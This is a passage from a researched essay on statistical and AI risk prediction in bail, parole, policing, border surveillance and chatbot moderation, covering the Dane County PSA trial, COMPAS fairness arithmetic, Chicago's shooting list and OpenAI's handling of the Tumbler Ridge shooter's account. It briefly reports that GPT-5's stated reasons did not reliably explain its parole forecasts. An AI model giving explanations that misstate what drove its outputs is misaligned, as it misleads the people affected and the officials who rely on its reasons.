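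The sample is small, and the two methods had different information, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 reasons better from the same facts. The transcripts may contain things that the 91 facts leave out. Other studies fit that explanation. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) gave a language model only tabular facts about defendants, and its predictions added nothing to those of an ordinary statistical model. None of the facts predicted reoffending well, so this was a hard test. In contrast, *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used AI to measure features of messages that inmates in a low-security facility had written to each other, and these measures helped predict who would reoffend.

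*Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (Mallari, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) tested three language models older than GPT-5 on predicting reoffending. It measured both their accuracy and their agreement with people's judgements, and concluded that such models were not the right tools for decisions of this kind. Stronger models than GPT-5 now exist, so its result is probably a low estimate of what language models can do with a transcript.

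Laqueur and Copus also found that the reasons GPT-5 gave did not reliably explain its predictions. A prisoner who lost parole because of such a forecast might spend a year addressing a stated reason that had played no part in it. If parole boards used these forecasts routinely, prisoners would also have a reason to rehearse whatever improved their forecasts, much as von Hirsch and Gottfredson expected RAND's respondents to change their answers once their sentences depended on those answers.

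### What judges did with the scores

The most careful test of a score in a working court took place in Dane County. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the lawyers and the court commissioner, the judicial officer who runs bail hearings there, received the PSA and its recommendation in only a randomly chosen half of the hearings. The commissioner could always overrule the recommendation.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. The researchers knew what the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) recommended in every case, including those where the commissioner didn't.

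| Recommendation and decision | Commissioner did not see the PSA | Commissioner saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both for release without payment | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both for cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| PSA for cash bail, commissioner for release without payment | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| PSA for release without payment, commissioner for cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Commissioners disagreed with the PSA's recommendation in 30% of cases when they didn't see it and about 25% when they did. In most of the remaining disagreements, commissioners were more lenient than the PSA recommended. They followed a recommendation of cash bail only about half the time, even when they saw the PSA. The share of defendants who had to pay barely changed, from 25.2% to 25.6%, because seeing the score led commissioners to impose cash bail on some people and drop it for others.

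Researchers can't directly observe whether the score helped commissioners sort people better, because nobody knows how a defendant who had to pay bail would have behaved if released without payment. Randomisation lets them make the comparison anyway. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 defendants would stay out of trouble if the court released them without payment. Because chance decided whether the commissioner saw the score, that number should be about the same in both groups. If the commissioner released 550 of these 700 without seeing the score and 560 after seeing it, needless bail orders fell from 150 to 140. The difference is 10 whatever the true total is, so the researchers don't need to know it.

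By this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement, as the commissioner made about as many mistakes with the PSA as without it. They also worked out limits on how well the PSA would have done if the court had always followed it. The court would have ordered bail for substantially more people who didn't need it, particularly among non-white defendants, with no clear reduction in missed offenders. The result was much the same when they gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a now-old language model. The best rule they found was to show the commissioner the PSA only for defendants with a violence flag and fairly high scores for missing court and new crime. Compared with never showing it, this would have prevented about one mistake in every hundred cases.

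*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) gives the final results. Among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got release without payment when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58% when the commissioner did not. Most of the difference came from bail set at $500 or less. But 28% of defendants in the PSA group committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change either.

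Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations. The PSA may not have sorted Dane County's defendants well, since those with high scores for missing court missed it only a little more often than those with low scores. Bail may also have had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that it would change what only about 5% of defendants do, with this group misbehaving if released without payment but behaving if they had to pay. If that is right, even perfect forecasts would have achieved little by informing bail decisions.

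The trial is limited because the same commissioners heard cases with and without scores, and they may have applied what they learned from the PSA in hearings where they didn't see it. Cash bail also differs from detention, since many people paid and went home. The results are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if judges used a score to lock people up.

Since the early 2000s, Virginia judges have received risk scores for people convicted of certain nonviolent felonies, with a recommendation to keep the lowest scorers out of prison and jail. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) compared defendants just above and below the cutoff, and sentences before and after the scores were introduced. The scores led judges to give high scorers longer sentences and low scorers shorter ones, but the study found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending.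 Judges also seemed to rely on the scores less over time.

One reason was that judges kept overruling the tool for young defendants. Youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending, so the tool rated them as high risk. Judges showed them leniency anyway, because courts have long treated youth as a reason for less blame. Von Hirsch and Greenwood disagreed over this same choice between blame and predicted risk. Studies comparing judges with a model may therefore count some judgments about blame as bad forecasts.

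Other courts have had similar experiences. In a large Texas county, a risk-assessment policy increased release without cash bail and reduced detention, but both effects disappeared within two months. New York City judges don't follow their assessment's recommendations, and their departures from them are inconsistent across races, according to research that Shang (2025) summarises in *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?*. *Man and machine* concludes that scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

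Much more changed in some other places that adopted the PSA, but the scores may not have been the cause. New Jersey introduced the PSA in 2017, and the number of people in its jails fell from 15,006 in 2012 to 7,937 in 2019, with little change in new arrests or court appearances. But the state nearly abolished money bail at the same time, and part of the fall came before the PSA. In Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, the largest change in release conditions came at a hearing held before anyone had calculated the PSA score. Researchers there suggested that the reform had changed the court's culture, which is a benefit but not evidence that the forecasts helped.

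A risk score has far more power when officials can't overrule it. Commissioners in Dane County can, but Louisiana now bars prisoners with a moderate or high score from asking for parole. Route Fifty (2025) describes a nearly blind man of 70, in a wheelchair, who lost his chance of a parole hearing because a computerised system had rated him a moderate risk. About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some would have been ineligible anyway.

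A trial in Iowa may soon provide better evidence on parole. The University of Nebraska at Omaha's *Could an algorithm help solve prison overcrowding* (2025) announces that, for a year, the state's parole board will receive an algorithm's yes-or-no release recommendation in a random subset of cases. The algorithm is meant to find low-risk prisoners for earlier release, the use that Gottfredson and Gottfredson favoured.

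### Errors in different groups

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the news organisation ProPublica, started the best-known dispute about risk scores. It compared the COMPAS scores of several thousand people arrested in Broward County with their records over the next two years. Among defendants with no new offence, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that the scores meant the same thing for both races. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants had reoffended.

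Northpointe and ProPublica both had their figures right. Northpointe was defending calibration, which means that people with the same score are equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group. ProPublica was comparing false-positive rates. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score usually can't also have equal false-positive rates for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
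| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 400 | 300 |
| People flagged | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 300 (60%) | 150 (60%) |
| Unflagged people who reoffend | 100 of 500 (20%) | 150 of 750 (20%) |
| Harmless people flagged | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Reoffenders missed | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

The tool is calibrated, since the people it flags have a 60% chance of reoffending in both groups. Yet among people who never reoffend, members of group A are more than twice as likely to be flagged as members of group B. More people in group A, including many who never reoffend, have the characteristics the tool uses to predict reoffending.

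No cleverer design can avoid this. As before, let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of reoffenders the tool catches and *f* the false-positive rate, and let *p* be the share of flagged people who reoffend. For every flagged person who reoffends, (1 − *p*)/*p* flagged people don't. Flagged reoffenders make up *sb* of the whole group and flagged harmless people make up *f*(1 − *b*), so

*f* = *s* × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

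If *p* and *s* are the same in two groups but *b* differs, *f* must differ too. The exceptions are tools of little practical use, such as one that never flags a harmless person or one that catches nobody.

In Lucas County, Ohio, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) predicted new arrests equally well for Black and white defendants, but false positives were more common among Black defendants. A court could equalize the false-positive rates by setting a different threshold for each race. It would then treat defendants with the same risk differently because of their race, releasing some and holding others.

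The base rates in this arithmetic come from arrests. If the police arrest members of group A more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between 40% and 30% comes from policing rather than conduct. The scores would still look calibrated, because they are checked against the same biased arrest data. Some disparities are also avoidable. Advancing Pretrial reports a 2023 study that limited the PSA's criminal-history items to recent years instead of a whole lifetime. This reduced the share of Black people in the high-risk group without making the predictions less accurate.

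### Conduct or background

A score can be accurate but give little information about the person who receives it. Suppose half the people in one district are arrested again within two years, compared with a fifth of those in another. A tool that scored everyone in the first district at 50% and everyone in the second at 20% would be well calibrated and better than guessing, but it could not distinguish between people in the same district.

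*Is Your Model Predicting the Past?* (Hardt and Kim, 2022) proposes a test of how far a tool's predictions rest on people's backgrounds. The paper separates a person's background, such as place of birth or parents' education, from facts over which the person has some control. A tool is a pure backward predictor if, among people with the same background, its scores have no connection with the outcome it is meant to predict. It is a pure forward predictor if its scores have no connection with background. Most real tools fall between the two.

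Hardt and Kim find the best possible forecast from the background facts alone and compare its errors with the tool's. They don't simply delete those facts from the tool, because other facts can stand in for them, as an address can for race. If the tool is wrong about 33% of people and the forecast from background alone is wrong about 34%, the tool's other information has improved its accuracy by only one percentage point. A second version of the test measures how well the background predicts the tool's score. An auditor can run it without knowing the outcomes or the tool's formula, so it suits commercial products like COMPAS and cases where a court has detained the person.

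Hardt and Kim first tried the test outside the courts. They used a survey of 28,512 Americans to predict who would have high medical costs over a year. Demographic facts such as age, race and marital status predicted this almost as well as the full survey did. They also cite a study of an early-warning system in Wisconsin's schools, which predicted well but relied mostly on pupils' surroundings, such as how many children at their school qualified for cheap lunches. Such a forecast could help a state decide which schools need money. It is much less useful for choosing which pupils within a school to help, because if all of a forecast's accuracy comes from pupils' backgrounds, the state could shuffle the scores among pupils from the same background without making the forecast less accurate.

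In one analysis of COMPAS, the number of earlier convictions alone seemed to account for all of the score's predictive power. This agrees with Dressel and Farid's two-item formula. The data came from ProPublica's investigation and have well-known faults, but the result counts against the idea that a long questionnaire lets COMPAS predict a defendant's conduct better than a clerk could from the defendant's criminal record.

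Convictions are mostly a record of what someone chose to do, although policing also affects them, so Hardt and Kim's analysis does not show that COMPAS judges people by things they could never control. Hardt and Kim accept that what counts as background is open to debate and that timing alone can't settle it. COMPAS is a backward predictor if background includes earlier convictions, but it may not be if background includes only birthplace and parents' education.

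A forecast that "predicts the past" can still be correct. A man with ten convictions is more likely than Allen to be arrested again. The test concerns the narrower claim that a score adds information about a particular person's future beyond what his category implies. Hardt and Kim say that where a tool can't clearly beat the background forecast, governments should hesitate to base policy on it and consider changing the background conditions instead.

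Allen and Baker would get the same score from a tool that counts only convictions, because neither man has any. A tool that scores them differently must use something else, such as Allen's schooling or lack of a job. The court would then need to know how much of the gap reflects what each man has done, and how much someone could have predicted from the homes they grew up in.

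## Records of AI systems used outside the courts

In Dane County, the lawyers saw the same risk score as the court commissioner and could argue about it at the bail hearing. Police forces, border agencies and companies also act on forecasts, but usually without a hearing, and the person affected may never learn that one was made. Evidence about these systems comes mostly from audits, journalism and documents that officials released on request.

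### Chicago's list

From 2012 to 2019 the Chicago police used a series of programs to forecast who would be involved in a shooting. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) is RAND's evaluation of the first version, which forecast only who would be murdered. For each person, that version counted the murder victims who had been arrested with that person, and the victims who had been arrested with one of that person's co-arrestees. If the police had once arrested Allen and Baker together and Allen was later murdered, Baker's score would rise even if he had done nothing since the arrest.

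In March 2013 police headquarters used the scores and its own intelligence to draw up a list of 426 people, and sent the names to district commanders with almost no guidance. Most commanders told officers to visit the people on the list or approach them if they saw them. Only one of the 22 district commanders' offices formally notified people that they were at risk, in visits made with a charity that arranged services.

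The table shows where the city's 405 murder victims of the following year came from.

| Group | People | Murder victims | Share of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the list | 426 | 3 | 0.7% |
| Others with an arrest link to a murder victim | 17,754 | 64 | 0.4% |
| Others with an arrest record | 855,527 | 253 | 0.03% |
| Residents with no criminal record | Almost 2 million | 85 | Under 0.01% |

The 426 people on the list were in unusual danger, but even if the police had protected all of them perfectly, they would have prevented fewer than 1% of the murders. To protect the next 64 victims, they would have had to watch over more than 17,000 other people.

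Some people with high scores never went on the list, so Saunders and colleagues could compare them with similar people who did. Being on the list made no measurable difference to whether someone was shot or killed. It did bring more attention from the police, and people on the list were nearly three times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police explained that after a shooting, officers looked for suspects on the list, which was a forecast of who might be murdered.

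The list may have helped the police catch some guilty people, but the evidence is weak. Only nine people on the list were arrested for a shooting, compared with five in the matched group, and the police data had no date for four of the nine shootings.

Using the list for leads also makes later forecasts harder to judge. The program's developers reported that 29% of the 400 people ranked highest by a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which is far better than the first version did. But if detectives look first at people with high scores, those people will be arrested more often, and the forecast will seem more accurate than it was. The newer versions also combined the risk of shooting someone with the risk of being shot, so a correct forecast did not mean that the person had hurt anybody.

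By July 2018 the Chicago police held risk scores for 399,412 people, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020). The program scored everyone the police had arrested in the previous four years, so someone arrested once for a minor driving offence could have a score. The program was meant partly to protect likely victims, but it left out many people who had already been shot. Gunshot victims with no arrests had no score because the police had no identification number for victims.

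The program also counted arrests that never led to a conviction, so a man acquitted in court could still have a higher score because of the charge. Under police rules, people who received a warning visit could face harsher charges if the police arrested them again. The Chicago Office of Inspector General said this may in effect have punished some people for crimes they had never been convicted of, but it did not count how many.

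The scores stayed the same from August 2016 to January 2019, whatever people did in the meantime. Every officer could look them up, and from 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports. Senior staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access, but the sheriff's office, the mayor's office and the county prosecutors had received scores. One district commander thought about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but confirmed gang members made up 16% in the police department's data.

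Neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions two to five. When RAND published its study of the first version, the police replied that they were already using the fifth. The police closed the programme in November 2019, after receiving $3.8 million in federal grants to develop it.

When officials forecast violence, warning high-risk people directly and offering them help can be more useful than giving them extra police attention. The R Street Institute, a think tank, contrasts this approach, called focused deterrence, with Chicago's list. A review of two dozen evaluations found that most focused deterrence programmes reduced violence. But Saunders and colleagues point out that police and community workers had chosen the people for such programmes without predictive software. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the warnings and help than for algorithmic forecasts.

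Police can still treat people badly after telling them about a forecast. Slides from the National Academies describe a sheriff's programme in Pasco County, Florida, in which people on a list of prolific offenders received a letter and a visit. A federally sponsored assessment found little further police action on average, but the Tampa Bay Times reported cases of intimidation and harassment. Both could be true, since the average can be low even if officers repeatedly visit a few families.

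### Drivers chosen by their routes

In November 2025 the Associated Press revealed that the US Border Patrol was monitoring millions of drivers across the country. Its report, published by PBS as *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (2025), says that cameras record licence plates and an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route. The San Antonio Observer's *Border Patrol’s Roadway Surveillance Flags Ordinary Trips As ‘Suspicious’ And Triggers Detentions* adds that the system tracks how often drivers approach the border and how soon they return. People who visit relatives or deliver goods near the border make the same quick trips that may suggest smuggling.

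Border Patrol hid some of its cameras in ordinary traffic equipment and had access to plate data from other agencies and private companies, according to OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025). The programme has run under presidents of both parties.

When the algorithm flags a car, federal agents may ask local police to stop it. The officers often give the driver another reason, such as speeding or failing to signal, according to FIPA's summary of the investigation. Some stops have led to searches and arrests. In a letter to the border agency, Senator Markey's office describes the stated reasons as pretexts.

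Even a short traffic stop seems harder to justify than the metal detector at President Reagan's speech. Everyone in Reagan's audience went through the detector and knew what it was for, whereas the Border Patrol picks out particular drivers and leaves them to think they were stopped for speeding. A driver who doesn't know that the route led to the stop can't explain the trip, and a judge who later reviews the case may see only a traffic offence.

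The secrecy also makes errors hard to count. If officers search a car and find nothing, they may record the encounter as an ordinary traffic stop. Journalists can establish that the programme exists and that people have been searched because of it, but to calculate the false discovery rate they would need to know how many flagged cars officers stopped and how many of those stops produced evidence of smuggling. The Border Patrol does not appear to have published either number. The number of arrests would not be enough, because a search can uncover an offence unrelated to the forecast.

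### Predicting homicide in England and Wales

In April 2025 the campaign group Statewatch published documents about a British government study called the Homicide Prediction Project. The Ministry of Justice (2023) had told a member of the public who asked about it that the work was only research and would not affect how the justice system treated any individual. But the documents mentioned the system's "future operationalisation", so officials had at least considered using it. In a later reply, the Ministry of Justice (2024) said it had carried out no internal review of the project.

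The two sides also disagree about whose data the project used. Statewatch says Greater Manchester Police shared information on 100,000 to 500,000 people, including suspects, victims and witnesses. The Ministry of Justice had said it took police data only on people with at least one conviction. Part of the disagreement may be about wording, since someone with a conviction can also appear in police files as a victim or a witness.

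In *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service*, published in December 2025, Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues studied 274,811 people who had a conviction and a completed risk assessment before 2015. They used what officials knew at the start of 2015 to forecast who would be convicted of serious violence in the next nine years. Serious violence included homicide and other attacks that caused serious harm. About 4.2% of the group were convicted of such an offence.

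When tested on people it had not seen before, the model was correct for 18% of the men it flagged and 4.5% of the women. The report's summary gives a higher figure for women, one in 15 (about 6.7%), which seems to average this result with the result on the data used to build the model.

The flagged men were still four times as likely as the average man in the study to commit serious violence. But the model classified 93.5% of men correctly, while flagging nobody would have classified 95.5% correctly. Setchi and colleagues do not report what share of the violent men the model caught, but their other figures imply that it missed roughly four in five.

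The project was originally meant to test whether local police data would improve the forecasts. Adding the data to the main model made no difference, though it covered only about 8% of the people. According to the documents Statewatch obtained, health information, such as mental illness and addiction, was expected to have "significant predictive power". In the finished study, no health item was among the 100 most useful for men, but depression and other psychological problems did help to predict violence by women. The ministry had only limited health data, much of it self-reported, so better records might give a different result.

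The clearest warning sign for men was violence in prison. Men under 25 who had assaulted staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later. This evidence comes from the men's own acts. It also suggests that an agency can sometimes improve a forecast by using its existing records better, without collecting intimate information about people's health.

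Setchi and colleagues report that false-positive rates were similar across ethnic groups once they allowed for differences in reoffending and other characteristics such as age. As with COMPAS, members of a group with more convictions can still face more false positives overall.

The study did not change how anyone was treated, but the ministry already uses other forecasts. Statewatch found that staff assess more than 1,300 people a day with the Offender Assessment System, which helps prison and probation officers plan sentences and supervision. Prisoners told Statewatch that they had been unable to correct false information in the system. Setchi and colleagues say that staff always combine these scores with professional judgement. That protects a prisoner from false information only if the officer knows which facts are wrong.

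*Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the state planned to start testing a new classification system in some men's prisons on 1 December 2026. The system forecasts violence from data that staff can analyse continuously, whereas the old one relied on scheduled reviews. A prisoner's security level affects how freely he can move and whether he can take some courses, so a false positive could keep him out of training that would help him after release. A false negative could leave a violent man with too little supervision around other prisoners and staff.

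Officials expect the new system to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but they did not explain in their announcement how they calculated this. If the old system was right about 20 of every 100 men it flagged, a 30% improvement might mean that the new one is right about 26. Saunders and colleagues gave a more extreme example, in which a program that identifies six future killers instead of one has improved by 500%, even if it still misses nearly all the others.

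### Chatbot users and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Q107's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* reports that the victims were her mother, her half-brother, and five pupils and a staff member at the local secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 other people were injured.

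In June 2025, automated systems at OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, had flagged conversations in which she described scenarios involving gun violence, according to CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic. The company banned her account. OpenAI confirmed to CP24 (2026) that staff considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not justify it. The law firm Edelson, which is campaigning for OpenAI to disclose more, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some of them wanted to contact the police.

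OpenAI banned the account because she had already broken its rules, but its standard for reporting her to the police depended on a prediction of what she would do. Seek Your Sounds quotes the company's test as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". OpenAI said that her conversations did not appear to meet that test.

The ban did little to restrain her. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). Even an effective ban would only have kept her off one chatbot. It would not have stopped her from getting a gun or going to the school, and OpenAI could no longer have seen what she wrote.

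The software flagged the account, but the people who reviewed it judged that she fell below the threshold for a report, which made this a false negative. The word "imminent" probably made a large difference. A company that reports only imminent attacks is looking for emergencies in which the police must arrive within hours, but the shooting happened more than seven months after the ban. Requiring only a credible danger might have led to a slower response, such as a conversation with her family or a check on whether she could get a gun.

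OpenAI defended a high threshold for reports by arguing that too many would do harm, and said that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person. Although that sounds trivial compared with eight deaths, the company had to choose a rule for everyone who writes about violence, including novelists, frightened people and teenagers showing off, without knowing which of them would kill.

It is also uncertain what a report would have achieved. The police might have found grounds to act, or they might have visited once and left. If a visit had prevented the attack, nobody would have known, and the report would now look like a false alarm.

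A hypothetical example shows what a company gives up by moving the threshold. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 100 of them will carry out a serious attack within a year. Software flags 90 of them and one in every 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 harmless people. Employees then read the flagged conversations and decide whom to report.

| | Strict reviewers | Cautious reviewers |
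|---|---|---|
| Future attackers reported | 45 | 72 |
| Harmless people reported | 100 | 1,000 |
| Future attackers missed | 55 | 28 |

The cautious reviewers report 27 more attackers and 900 more harmless people, or about 33 harmless people for each extra attacker. The extra reports could well be justified if the police respond with a short, polite visit and such visits often prevent attacks. They are much harder to justify if the police respond with an armed raid or keep a permanent file on everyone reported. The company controls the threshold for reporting but not what the police do afterwards, so it can't determine alone whether the extra reports are justified.

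A threat in someone's own words can be better evidence than a score based on age and arrests, but its value depends on exactly what the person wrote. Early reports described the Tumbler Ridge conversations only in general terms, and without the text, an outsider can't tell whether the employees overlooked a plan or read something that thousands of harmless users also write.

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the shooting. Seek Your Sounds reports that company representatives had a previously arranged meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting and did not mention their earlier concerns. The next day, they asked for a police contact. On 26 February the company announced "immediate steps" in response to the killings, and it gave the police the second account.

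One terrible case is a strong reason to re-examine a threshold, but it can't show where the threshold should be. To work that out, OpenAI would have to count how many accounts its staff reviewed for possible violence and how many they reported. Somebody would then have to find out what the users it reported and those it didn't went on to do. OpenAI can't learn this from its own records, because chat logs usually don't show whether a user later committed a crime.

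## What a false alarm costs: thresholds, surveys and valuations

Even if OpenAI knew exactly how many of the users it flagged would attack someone, it would still have to decide how many needless reports to the police were worth making to prevent one attack. A standard formula turns that decision into a threshold for reporting, but someone first has to judge how bad a needless report is and how bad a missed attack is.

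### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a court must either detain Allen or release him, and the chance that he will commit a violent crime if released is *p*. Let *C*₁ be the cost of detaining him if he is harmless, and *C*₂ the cost of the crime if the court releases him and he commits it. "Cost" here covers any harm, not only money. Detaining him is a mistake only if he is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*₁. Releasing him is a mistake only if he offends, so its expected cost is *pC*₂. Detention is the cheaper choice when *pC*₂ is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*₁, which means when

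*p* > *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *C*₂).

If a missed crime is ten times as bad as a needless detention, the threshold for detention is 1/11, or about 9%. If a needless detention is ten times as bad as a missed crime, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Two judges who agree that Allen's risk is 30% could therefore reach opposite decisions.

The formula assumes that detention always prevents the crime. If it prevents only a share *e* of the crimes, the threshold rises to *C*₁ / (*C*₁ + *eC*₂). When a crime is ten times as bad as a needless detention and detention prevents half of the crimes, the court should detain only people whose predicted risk is above 17%. If detention prevents a tenth of the crimes, the threshold is 50%, and if it prevents none, no forecast can justify detention.

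The formula also leaves out the harm of detaining a real future offender, who loses his freedom and perhaps his job although he has not yet committed the crime. If his loss counts as much as a harmless man's, the harm from every detention is *C*₁, and the threshold becomes *C*₁ / *C*₂. The table shows how much each change matters.

| A missed crime, compared with a needless detention | Basic formula | Detention prevents half the crimes | The offender's own loss also counts |
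|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as bad | 9% | 17% | 10% |
| Equally bad | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| One-tenth as bad | 91% | 95% | Never detain |

Counting the offender's loss hardly matters when the feared crime is much worse than the detention, but it rules out nearly all detention when the two are about equally bad. Detention may also make people more likely to offend later, as Roodman found for prison in several studies. If it added five percentage points to everyone's risk of an equally bad crime after release, the 10% in the last column would become 15%.

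Courts can only estimate *p*, and some of the people with the highest estimates just had an unusually bad year. Chaiken and Rolph (1978), in *Selective Incapacitation Strategies Based on Estimated Crime Rates*, considered a policy of longer sentences for everyone whose estimated crime rate was above a threshold. They recommended a Bayes estimate, which moves each person's estimated rate towards the group average. They calculated that, for the same cost, this prevents more crimes than using each person's record unadjusted, and gives fewer long sentences to people who seldom offend.

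### Ten guilty to one innocent

The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer". Uhl (2023), in *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person go Free*, describes this as the most famous statement of a long legal tradition. Blackstone was not doing decision theory, but if a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict only when it is at least 91% sure of guilt.

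Applying the same ratio to forecasts would rule out detaining almost anyone because of a risk score. Even among New Jersey defendants with the PSA's highest score for new crime, only 53% were charged with a new offence of any kind.

There are good reasons not to apply the ratio unchanged to forecasts. A false negative is usually worse in a forecast than in a trial, because detaining a future offender may spare a victim, whereas convicting a guilty man doesn't undo his crime. Convicting the wrong person of a real crime also lets the guilty one go free, as the law professor Brandon Garrett and his colleagues point out in the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, while detaining a harmless man on a forecast lets no culprit escape. But the harmless man loses just as much liberty as an innocent convict, and he can't clear himself with an alibi because the predicted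 crime hasn't happened.

Some lawyers doubt the ratio even for trials. Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, points out that death was the only penalty for many crimes in Blackstone's time, and argues that his principle may now do innocent defendants little good, or even harm them, once its effects on the whole system are counted. A reply, *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, disputes those effects and argues that the principle helps innocent defendants by promoting equality. Whoever is right about trials, the historical point matters for forecasts, because a ratio that made sense when the accused could be hanged may not suit a decision about supervision or a bank account.

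Most Americans don't share Blackstone's preference, at least when they can call wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad. *Error Aversions and Due Process* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2023) draws on surveys of more than 12,000 people, 63% of whom rated the two errors equally bad. That was the majority view among Democrats, Republicans and independents. A sizeable minority of all respondents thought wrongful acquittals were worse. If the errors are equally bad, the formula gives a threshold of 50%.

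These attitudes also affect verdicts. Mock jurors who thought convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty were equally bad, or that acquitting the guilty was worse, were more likely to convict. In a later experiment, researchers at the Wilson Center for Science and Justice gave people a burglary case in which the defence lawyer sometimes reminded the jury of Blackstone's ratio. The reminder did not sway jurors already inclined to convict.

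Other surveys have found more support for Blackstone. The American Judges Association's *Better to Let a Guilty Man Go Free?* (2015) summarises a study of over 500 adults in which a majority said that wrongful convictions were the worse error. The Cato Institute's *Blackstone's Ratio* reports a 2015 survey in which between 55% and 64% of each party's supporters thought it worse to imprison 20,000 innocent people than to let 20,000 guilty people go free. The surveys probably disagree partly because only some invited people to call the errors equal.

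All of these surveys asked about convictions. Someone who thinks it equally bad to convict the innocent and to free the guilty might still object strongly to jailing a person for something that hasn't happened.

### The ratio Philadelphia chose

Philadelphia's probation and parole department had to choose its own ratio of the harm from a missed case to the harm from a false alarm, because it wanted a statistical model that took both into account. In 2005 it asked researchers at the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which of its roughly 50,000 clients would kill or try to kill someone. Most officers supervised 150 to 200 people each and saw them about once a month. The department planned a special unit for the clients most likely to kill.

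In *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*, Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) asked officials how bad each kind of error would be. The officials thought it would be very bad to miss a future killer. They were not especially troubled by false positives, because the main loss would be the expense of extra services, and providing those might be a good idea anyway. When the researchers pressed for a figure, the officials agreed that a false negative was about ten times as bad as a false positive.

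The researchers used random forests, a method in which a program builds hundreds of decision trees, each from a random sample of past cases. Each tree sorts people by facts such as whether they are under 23, and the forecast for a new person is the one most trees give. To build in the officials' ratio, the researchers changed how often people charged with homicide or attempted homicide appeared in the samples, until the model made about ten false positives for every false negative. They then tested the model on cases they had not used to build it, following each person for two years.

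| | Charged with homicide or attempted homicide | Not charged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 | 2,340 |
| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 | 30,850 |
| Total | 345 | 32,845 | 33,190 |

About 6% of the flagged people faced such a charge, compared with 1% of everyone in the test. The model missed 57% of those charged and wrongly flagged 15 people for every one it flagged correctly.

On these results, the department would have done better by the officials' own ratio to flag no one. If a missed case is ten times as bad as a false positive, the model's errors were as bad as 4,173 false positives (2,193 plus ten times 198). Flagging no one would have missed all 345 cases, which is as bad as 3,450 false positives. Berk and his colleagues matched the cost ratio to the number of false positives per false negative. But the decision to flag people should depend on the number of false positives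 per *true* positive, because true positives are the cases in which extra supervision might save someone.

Flagging these people makes sense only if a missed case is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm, or 30 times if the special unit prevents half of the attacks. Many people would accept either ratio when a missed case could mean a killing and a false alarm means some extra appointments. The officials may have chosen too low a ratio, which suggests how hard it is to choose a sensible one before seeing the errors it produces.

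When the department began using forecasts for all new cases in 2009, it redefined "high risk" to mean likely to be charged with murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime within two years. Barnes and Hyatt (2012), in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending*, report that the leaders first proposed a ratio of ten for these forecasts too. An early model using that ratio put far more people in the high-risk group than officers could supervise. The department could manage about 15% of its cases at that level, so the researchers tried lower ratios until the group was small enough.

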